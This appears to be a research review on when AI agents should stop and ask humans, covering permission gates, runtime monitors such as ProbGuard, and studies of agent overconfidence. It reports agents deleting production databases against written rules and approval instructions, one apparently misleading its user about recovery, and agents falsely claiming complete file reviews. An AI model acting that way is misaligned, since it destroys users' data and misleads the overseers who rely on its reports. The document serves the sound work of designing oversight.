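Benchmarks can test whether an agent asks at the right time because their designers know what information is missing. In HiL-Bench, agents did much worse when they had to ask for information than when they had all of it from the start. Given three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks with full information and 39% when it had to ask. On programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5% on the database tasks.

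These falls partly reflect a strict design. Each task has three to five gaps, and an agent must close all of them to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of closing each gap would close all the gaps in a four-gap task only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report recall, the share of gaps an agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. They combine the two in a score that falls if an agent asks about too few gaps or asks too many irrelevant questions. An agent that uncovers 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores under 15%. The highest score was 57.5%, by Opus 4.6 on the database tasks.

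The models also failed in different ways. OpenAI's models seldom noticed that anything was missing, and they worked from wrong assumptions. Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This kind of failure is encouraging for system designers because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could hand control to a human when the agent states that it is stuck.

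*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out. The other is identical except for one change that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail or two records that contradict each other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. The scores had little to do with how well a model solved ordinary tasks, so more capable models won't necessarily be better at knowing when to ask.

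Some agents recognised the problem too late. Asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then reported that the rebooking had failed. That report would count as appropriate caution if the agent were only answering a question, but it was useless to a traveller who now had no flight.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that agents also ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging whether an agent should ask. Ten models read 48 short scenarios and decided whether an agent should take a proposed action or ask first, then carried out the same tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked less often when they had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of its own runs. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action,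 so the experiment can't identify the cause. It does show that a model's judgements about when to ask are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

Agents also have to ask questions that the user can answer. Pochampally replied to 227 of the agents' questions with a plain "yes". The agents went ahead 97.5% of the time when they had only asked for permission, but a third of the time when they had asked about timing, because "yes" didn't answer that question. A handover with only an approve button would fail in the same way.

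The most practical result is that three of the models made the right decision at least 97% of the time in cases where a written policy settled whether to ask. An operator can therefore get much better behaviour by stating which actions need approval than by relying on the agent's sense of what is risky. But these cases were short and artificial, with the rule nearby. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database despite a written rule against destructive commands.

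## The case for stopping on consequences rather than on doubt

A rule in an agent's instructions works only if the agent applies it. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit wiped a user's database during a freeze on all changes, and later wrote that it had ignored an instruction not to proceed without human approval. Designers who distrust such instructions would enforce the rule with software outside the agent and base it on what an action could do. Deleting a production database would then need a person's approval even if the agent were certain that it should, because the agent could still be wrong and its certainty would not reduce the damage.

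### A guess about a storage volume

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, published the message the agent wrote when he confronted it about the deletion. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). In the same message, which Gizmodo also quotes, it said it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

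The message is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to an accusation. The Replit agent's statements after its mistake were also unreliable, since it appears to have misled the user about whether he could recover the data. But if the PocketOS agent did guess, it either had no doubt or acted despite its doubt. A gate on deletions would have stopped the call in both cases, while a trigger based on the agent's stated doubt would have failed.

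Crane wrote that the deletion erased three months of PocketOS's reservations and disrupted the business for 30 hours. Railway's chief executive said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane. Crane complained that the interface had no confirmation step, and asked for one that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. Only the text message would meet that requirement, because a coding agent can type a volume's name.

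The agent also had access that its task didn't require. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but that its interface didn't make the right choice obvious. With a token limited to staging, the call would have failed without anyone having to approve or reject it, so gates should be kept for dangerous actions that a task may need.

### How a permission gate works

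A permission gate holds certain actions until someone approves them. These are usually actions that are irreversible, reach people outside the organisation, or cost a lot of money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether a later action can make up for them fully, partly or not at all. Actions in the last group need explicit authorisation. One component of the architecture makes the decision, and four others carry it out by controlling network connections, identities, the machines that run the agent, and data.

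The decision component can step in at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the final audit record. For a gate, the important point is just before a tool call leaves the system, because this is the last moment at which blocking the call leaves nothing to undo. One of the operations available there is escalation, which passes the decision to someone with more authority. Applied to the deletion of a storage volume, it would work as follows:

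1. The agent proposes the deletion. The gate finds that the action is irreversible and holds the call.
2. The gate saves the agent's state and registers a request for approval, along with the context the approver needs, such as which services use the volume.
3. It sends the request to someone entitled to decide. For a production volume, that might be the database's owner and not the developer who started the task.
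4. The agent waits.
5. The approver responds, and the agent continues from its saved state.

Besides approving or refusing the call, the approver can rewrite the command, reduce the agent's access, delay the deletion until a backup has finished, or have the system reverse earlier steps. The definition sets no time limit, so an unanswered request holds up the task until somebody responds. By then another service may have started using the volume, so the gate should check the facts again before it releases the call.

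The architecture also limits what an agent can do on someone else's behalf. If a developer delegates a task to one agent and that agent delegates part of it to another, the second agent has only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. A developer who can't delete production volumes therefore can't get an agent to delete one.

This works only if the gate covers every route to the action. Railway delayed deletions made through its website but not those made through its API, which the agent at PocketOS used. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) explicitly assumes such coverage in its design, in which a language model can only propose changes and separate software carries them out. The software checks each proposal against the operator's policy and the true state of the system. It also checks whether the proposal fits the model's stated reason for it. A proposal to delete a production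 volume in order to repair a staging credential could fail both checks.

In a prototype for cloud infrastructure, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and the consistency check blocked the other 7%, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, so the result shows that the mechanism works on hazards its designers had in mind. The five-plane architecture has less evidence. Its decision software runs in microseconds, but nobody has yet tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents. In either design, the automatic checks take almost no time compared with waiting for a person.

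### Rules that run outside the agent

AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules. As He and Yu describe it, each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. A rule for the PocketOS case might read:

- Trigger: the agent is about to call the hosting provider.
- Condition: the call deletes a volume, and a production service uses that volume.
- Enforcement: hold the call and ask the database's owner.

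The rule applies however confident the agent is, and an auditor can read it. But someone has to think of the rule, and software has to be able to look up its condition. Here that requires an accurate list of which services use which volumes.

A rule of this kind also applies to only one moment. It can block a dangerous call, but some dangers build up over several steps, and by the time the last step breaks a rule, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

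### ProbGuard: estimating where the agent is heading

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that puts water on to boil and is then asked to fetch a parcel. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to the door are each safe. A monitor that checks only for violations will fire when the ten minutes are over. ProbGuard instead estimates, at every step, how likely the robot is to eventually break the rule.

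1. **Simplify the state.** An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
2. **Learn the transitions.** The designers record the agent doing the task many times and count how often one state follows another. In the stove example, the robot went from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "in the kitchen, stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%. The designers can also add one to the count of every possible transition, so that the model doesn't treat something as impossible merely because it didn't happen in the recordings.
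3. **Estimate the risk.** The monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay out of the unsafe states from its current state onwards.
4. **Intervene.** If this probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The model is a Markov chain, which means that the next state depends only on the present one. The risk calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes and turns it off 70% of the time, and leaves the room 30% of the time. Once outside, it returns in time 60% of the time and stays away too long 40% of the time. Let x be the chance of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen, and y the chance from outside:

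x = 0.3y

y = 0.4 + 0.6x

The solution is x ≈ 0.15 and y ≈ 0.49, so the robot has an 85% chance of staying safe when it is in the kitchen and a 51% chance once it has left. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 intervenes as soon as the stove is on. With a threshold of 0.7, it waits until the robot leaves the room, and with 0.5 it doesn't intervene before the violation.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, choosing the actions.

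| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented 94% of the unsafe behaviour, but it also prevented more than 80% of the successes. Warnings struck a much better balance, allowing almost as many completed tasks as the most lenient stopping rule, with half the unsafe behaviour. But a warning only adds text to the prompt, and the agent can ignore it. With warnings, one run in seven was still unsafe, which is far too many if the unsafe act is deleting a database.

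ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned in all seven and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The average warning came 15.84 seconds before the collision or violation in the best scenario and 0.01 seconds before it in the worst. Since the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to run, the shortest warning would arrive too late to help. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the longer warning is weak evidence that it can predict accidents.

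Calculating the risk took the household agent about 430 milliseconds per decision. Calculating it for every state in advance cut this to less than 50 milliseconds, even with 32 states. The number of states could become a problem for a coding agent, because each extra yes-or-no fact can double it. Five facts give up to 32 states, while 20 can give more than a million.

Rare disasters are harder to handle. The researchers recorded 30 runs per task, although by their own analysis a formal guarantee for the household agent would need between 530 and about 100,000. If an agent deletes the wrong volume once in 1,000 runs, 30 recordings will usually contain no such deletion, and a monitor that uses the raw counts would estimate the risk as zero. If the designers instead add one to each count, and the agent was in the relevant state 30 times with three possible next states, the estimated risk of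 a deletion at that step would be 1/33, or 3%, which is about 30 times the true rate. Both estimates would depend more on how the designers treat missing data than on how the agent behaves.

ProbGuard also depends on what its states record. If they record that an agent holds an access token but not where the token came from, ProbGuard can't distinguish an agent using its own token from one using a token it found in an unrelated file. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such history can bias the estimates. They present ProbGuard as a way to avoid the handwritten rules of AgentSpec, and it used 12% fewer language-model tokens in their comparison. Still, an expert has to define the unsafe states and write about 200 lines of code for each new field of use.

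### How many actions need a gate

Gates on irreversible actions would make an agent useless if most of its actions were irreversible. The best evidence that most are not comes from Anthropic, which had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%.

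At that rate, a gate on irreversible actions would stop one call in 125, while a gate on every call would also prompt a human about the other 124.

The figures for safeguards and human involvement are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so they treat its estimates as an upper bound. But customers may have safeguards that Anthropic can't see. The sample includes tests as well as real work, and it gives more weight to agents that make many small calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, whereas an agent that answers customers' emails might take an irreversible action in every task.

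The 0.8% figure has a more basic limitation, because Claude judged each call by itself. Whether a call is irreversible can depend on facts outside the call, such as whether the provider's API delays deletions. The figure would also leave out a harmful series of calls that each look reversible.

Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. This favours gates that stop only a few calls, chosen by their consequences.

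### Harmless steps and unread prompts

Critics of fixed lists point out that permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. In an example from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, an agent retrieves a sensitive document, summarises it, and sends the summary to someone outside the company. A gate on outside emails would hold the last step for approval, but the approver might see only a harmless-looking summary. An agent with a $100 limit per payment could also spend $1,800 in 20 payments of $90 without needing approval.

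Defenders reply that a gate can keep a record of the session. Once an agent has read a confidential document, the gate can block outside messages that it would otherwise allow, and it can compare total spending with a limit. It can also check the whole plan before the agent takes the first step. Another method, ProbGuard, assesses a step by where it tends to lead. These methods catch many more harmful sequences than a list of commands does, but each requires someone to specify the harmful result.

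Another objection is that people who see many prompts approve them without reading, and some turn them off. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work, and advises regulators not to require approval for every action.

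Watching works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach. It would not have saved PocketOS's database unless someone had interrupted the agent before it sent the single call that deleted the data. An operator can therefore keep prompts rare by using gates only for actions that a person couldn't interrupt in time or fix afterwards. For some of these actions, a delay is better than a prompt. Railway's 48-hour wait, for example, requires someone's attention only if the deletion was a mistake.

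### Doubt and consequence in one rule

Zhou and colleagues list both irreversible operations and low confidence as common reasons for an agent to stop and ask. A system that stopped for either reason would often stop unnecessarily. The threshold from the first section combines the two reasons by multiplying the chance that an action fails by the loss if it does. A trigger based on doubt or consequences alone treats the other factor as the same for every action.

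Suppose an agent is working to reduce a company's hosting bill. Asking a person costs $20, and for simplicity the person never makes a mistake. The doubt trigger makes the agent ask when the chance of failure is above 10%, and the gate makes it ask before every irreversible action.

| Action | Chance of failure | Loss | Expected loss | Doubt trigger | Gate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
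| Delete a storage volume | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 | Acts | Asks | Ask |
| Change the layout of a billing report | 40% | $200 | $80 | Asks | Acts | Ask |
| Delete a temporary file it created | 1% | $50 | $0.50 | Acts | Asks | Act |
| Open a file that may be the wrong one | 30% | $1 | $0.30 | Asks | Acts | Act |

The doubt trigger and the gate each make the worse choice in two of the four cases, while the cost threshold makes the better choice in all four. The doubt trigger's worst mistake is letting the agent delete the volume without asking, which costs $1,980 more on average than a handover. The gate's mistakes are small here, but they add up if the agent has many temporary files, since asking about 200 of them would waste $3,900.

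A threshold on expected loss works only if the agent's probabilities are right. If the agent reports a 0.01% chance of failure for the storage volume, the expected loss falls to $10 and the agent goes ahead. An operator who doesn't trust such estimates can set a floor, so that the monitor treats any chance of failure below, say, 1% as 1%. With a $20 threshold, any action that could lose more than $20 / 0.01 = $2,000 then goes to a person, however confident the agent is. For smaller losses, the decision can still depend on the agent's estimate.

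The loss figure must not come from the agent either. By its own account, the agent at PocketOS thought it was deleting a staging volume, so it would probably have reported a small loss as well as a small chance of failure. The monitor should instead look up which services use the volume, and assume the larger loss if it can't find out.

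## Does an agent's doubt predict its failures?

Teaching agents to ask for help works only if they report more doubt when they are about to fail. The triggers for permission gates and verified fallbacks don't depend on this. Researchers have tested whether agents' doubt predicts failure in coding, web research, question answering and text games. They found that agents are usually far too confident. Whether agents are still less confident when they fail than when they succeed depends on when they state their confidence and which runs the researchers compare.

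### Before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. A second agent built on the same model could read files but not run code. It estimated the chance of success before the work began, after an ordinary review of the finished change, and after a review with instructions to look for bugs.

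| Model and actual success rate | Estimate | Mean estimate | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After, ordinary review | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After, ordinary review | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
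| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After, ordinary review | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

For all three models, even the best of these estimates did worse than predicting the model's average success rate for every task. Claude's average was 27%, so this constant prediction would have had a Brier score of 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.20, better than the 0.26 for its bug-finding reviews.

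For all three models, estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, the early estimate was 45%, with a warning that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing the finished change, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the change didn't work. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain the difference in ranking. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

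Looking for bugs gave the best calibration, but for GPT it only lowered the estimates, by about as much on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points). Remapping the estimates from the ordinary reviews would have done this more easily and reduced the calibration error to 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests that the search found some real bugs, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

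A monitor would ideally use estimates made during the work. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. It fell in 97% of runs, and by slightly more in successes (46 points on average) than in failures (38), so a monitor that stopped a run whenever confidence fell would have stopped nearly all of them. Comparing different models' predictions would not have helped much. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

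### Confidence in the middle of a long search

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks in *Last Step Matters*. Five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, answered hard research questions by searching the web and reading pages. Attempts took 14 to 32 steps on average, depending on the benchmark. Each model tried each question eight times and stated its confidence at every step.

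At the last step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Mean confidence at halfway was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high. Remapping the confidence scores to match observed success rates could correct this overconfidence, but it would not make the halfway scores better at separating successes from failures.

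The main prompt asked whether the next step would find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right, so Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer. They tested these with one model on two of the three benchmarks, and confidence again became informative only near the end.

Their explanation is that agents often switch lines of search, so early confidence refers to a plan that the agent later drops. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, but the fourth search led it to the right person. A monitor set to stop the agent below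 60% confidence would have stopped it at that search.

After the last change of direction, confidence became much more informative. For GLM-4.7 on the hardest BrowseComp questions, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the change to 0.74 five steps after it. But nobody can tell at the time whether a change of direction is the last one.

When an agent answers research questions, the system can wait for its final confidence and start again if it is low, because a wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it. Li and colleagues found that this gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than having the agent pause and reflect whenever its confidence dropped. But an agent with write access can do damage at any step. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the database before it could have stated its final confidence.

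Command-line work may be an exception to the pattern. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, so an agent has more difficulty changing course and its early confidence stays relevant. Agents did change course less often on these tasks, doing so in half of the runs.

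A separate monitor may also detect trouble earlier than the agent does. Li and colleagues used GLM-5.1 to check GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, GLM-5.1's risk scores had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81.

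### What the alarm would do in 1,000 runs

Li and colleagues also report how many failures a monitor would catch if it flagged every run with confidence below 80% or 90%. The average failure rate across their 15 combinations of model and benchmark was 62% (a different average from the 31% success rate above). At that rate, 1,000 runs would contain 620 failures and 380 successes.

With a threshold of 80% at the halfway point, the monitor catches 384 of the failures, or 62%. Since 68% of the runs it flags are failures, it flags 384 / 0.68 = 565 runs, and 181 of those handovers are needless. The same calculation gives the other rows.

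| When the monitor checks | Flags confidence below | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 384 | 236 | 181 |
| Halfway | 90% | 595 | 25 | 335 |
| At the end | 80% | 285 | 335 | 15 |
| At the end | 90% | 471 | 149 | 64 |

An operator who picked 565 runs at random would catch about 350 failures, only 34 fewer than the halfway signal catches. Of the 435 runs the signal doesn't flag, 236 still fail.

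Suppose that a handover costs h, a failure costs L, and the person always rescues the run. Applying the 80% threshold halfway through a run prevents 384 failures with 565 handovers, so it beats never handing over only if L is more than about 1.5h. Moving from the 90% threshold to handing over every run prevents the last 25 failures with 70 more handovers, which is worthwhile if L is more than 2.8h. If the only options are these two thresholds, never handing over and always handing over, the signal improves the decision only when a failure costs between about 1.5 and 2.8 times as much as a handover. When a failure could mean losing a production database, the best policy is to hand over every run.

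Most operators would not deploy an agent that fails 62% of the time. But when failures are rarer, a smaller share of the alarms are correct. Suppose only 10 runs in 1,000 fail, and the monitor still flags 62% of failures and 48% of successes. It would catch about six failures and needlessly interrupt more than 470 successful runs.

### Reading the whole run

One way to improve the signal is to use data from across the run instead of a single figure from the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculated 48 features from the token probabilities of each completed run. These include how much the probabilities varied within a step, how they changed from one step to the next, their values at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A simple statistical model, trained on runs with known outcomes, uses these features to estimate the probability of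 success.

The method was tested on agents that answer questions by writing code to call tools, using six language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table compares the method with the agents' stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and expert questions from many fields (HLE).

| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole run |
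|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The method improved calibration much more than discrimination. On HLE, it nearly eliminated calibration error but ranked a success above a failure only 64% of the time. Much of the calibration gain comes from learning how often agents fail on a given benchmark, which doesn't help a monitor choose which runs to stop.

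Results on new kinds of task support this reading. When Zhang and colleagues trained the method on multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, it ranked successes above failures as well as it did after training on HLE itself (AUROC 0.645 in both cases), but its probabilities were much less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.504 instead of 0.031. A version trained on seven datasets did better on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks outside its training data, with a calibration error of 0.118 and an AUROC of 0.647. As with KnowNo, an operator therefore has to reset the threshold for new work.

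The method also needs a finished run. It can help decide whether to accept an agent's work, but these results don't show that it could stop an agent before a harmful step.

### Training on the eventual outcome

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains an agent to predict whether it will succeed. The agent states its confidence with every action, and training scores each figure against the outcome of the whole run, using a rule such as the Brier score. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training raised AUROC on recorded runs from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld (a text game that simulates household chores), from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (another text game) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop (a simulated online shop).

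These gains could reflect foresight about the run in progress, but the agent may also have learned which tasks are easy, or that long runs usually fail. Long runs usually fail because an agent that succeeds stops early, while one that is lost keeps going. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in the three environments, which beat the trained agent in both games. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and output length, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

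To separate task difficulty from foresight, Hathidara then trained the agent during live play and had it attempt each task several times. Comparing average confidence across tasks shows whether the agent is less confident on tasks it fails more often. Comparing confidence between successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing only steps with the same number also removes the effect of length.

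In ALFWorld, training raised the overall AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the scoring rule. A control that rewarded only the correct format reached 0.71. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, training didn't reliably improve the AUROC, which was 0.61 for the untrained agent and between 0.59 and 0.66 for the trained ones. Matching the steps by number didn't show a gain either. The agent had learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

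In TextWorld, the comparison within tasks did show a statistically significant gain over the first three steps, but AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, which is still chance level. In ALFWorld, calibration again improved more than discrimination. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.12 or less, largely because the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs.

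Counting only the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident raised the share that led to success from 49% to between 56% and 66%. An operator could still use the agent's early confidence to hand doubtful tasks to a person before the agent changes anything.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

Three North Carolina State University papers with an author in common argue that most published results on predicting agents' failures don't separate the difficulty of a task from the failure of a particular run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tried to fix two bugs ten times each. It fixed one bug nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, without using anything that happened in them.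 Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

In the datasets examined, more than 99.9% of the pairs that make up an ordinary AUROC came from different tasks. Among attempts by the same model at the same task, early predictions had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. This was true of the paper's own predictors, published monitors and methods that read a model's hidden states. Later predictions did better. For coding agents based on Llama 3, AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty.

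One of the monitors they rebuilt came from *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which reports an AUROC of 0.73 halfway through coding runs. The rebuilt monitor had an AUROC of 0.51 when ranking attempts at the same task after one turn. Part of the original result depends on checking each run at its halfway point, which a live monitor can't do because that point isn't known until the run ends. The halfway figures from Kaddour and colleagues and from Li and colleagues have the same weakness.

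Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same lack of early signal in 147,002 coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, 88% of the active runs in their largest dataset had already run tests, but a language model fine-tuned to spot failing runs ranked attempts at the same task no better than chance (0.50). The researchers also simulated restarting the runs that a simpler predictor scored lowest. Under a limit of 75,000 tokens, this solved up to two percentage points more tasks than restarting runs at random. Almost all of that gain came from which tasks the predictor selected, rather than which attempts at the same task. Letting every run continue did better than either restart policy in 216 of 224 configurations. Knowledge of task difficulty might similarly explain part of LEASH's lead over random handovers.

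The cause of a failure also determines what a monitor should do about it. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, recommend stopping or calling a person if the task is too hard, switching to a stronger model if the model is too weak, and retrying if the model could solve the task but this attempt went wrong. They studied seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 coding tasks. A score based only on how many other models had failed a task predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors based on the agent's run reached about 0.63, and gave no measurable improvement over knowing the task's difficulty and which model was running.

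A task's difficulty is a good reason to call a person, since the handover decision should depend on the chance of failure, whatever its cause. But an operator can often estimate difficulty before the agent starts, from the task's description or from earlier attempts, and hand the task to a person then. Monitoring the run is worthwhile only if it reveals something that the task description didn't.

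Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate from a simulation that a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping runs early solved more tasks with a fixed number of tokens. A much weaker signal could be worth using if handovers take little effort and failures do serious harm. None of the three papers tested agents' stated confidence. The encouraging results on TerminalBench might hold up within tasks, or they might reflect which tasks are hard.

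### Newer models

Kaddour and colleagues tested models released by February 2026, and later ones may judge their own work better. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models give clearer warnings. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more capable models' failures were harder to predict. AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Li and colleagues found no steady trend, although confidence at the halfway point was most informative for their most successful model, Kimi K2.6, with an AUROC of 0.67.

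Frontier agents' reports at the end of a task may also be unreliable, although stated confidence otherwise works best at that point. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked agents to review sets of files, using eight proprietary frontier models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models. In 68% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80% of those runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything. The team measured written reports, not numerical confidence, but a log of which files the agent opened would have shown the gap in either case.

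### The missing measurement

Researchers on both sides could accept that agents are overconfident, that confidence at the end of a research task is informative, and that agents can learn which tasks they tend to fail. They still disagree about whether an agent's doubt during a task helps predict if that particular run will fail, early enough for someone to act.

To settle this, researchers would need to run current agents on the same tasks many times and have them state their chance of success at fixed steps. They could then compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and step, as Hathidara did with a small model in text games. Coding and server administration are the most important tasks to test, because early confidence looked most promising there and mistakes can be permanent.

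An experiment on handovers would also need a different definition of failure. All of these studies of confidence count a run as failed when the agent doesn't complete the task or gets the answer wrong. But an agent can fail in that sense without doing any damage, and it can delete a colleague's files and still fix the bug it was given. The experiment should therefore also record the agent's confidence just before each action that it can't undo, in a sandbox where the researchers can see whether the action does harm. If confidence is clearly lower before the harmful actions, a monitor can use it to decide when to call a person. If it isn't, an operator should use doubt only to choose which tasks to give the agent, and should decide where the agent stops based on the consequences of each action.

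## Can people take over when they are called?

A monitor can call a person at the right moment and still fail, because nobody answers or because the person makes a worse decision than the agent would have. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long doubted that people make a dependable fallback. Most of their evidence comes from factories, cars and aircraft, but it bears directly on how many AI agents one person can supervise.

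### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator of an automated plant has to watch the system and take over when it can't handle a situation, and automation makes people worse at both.

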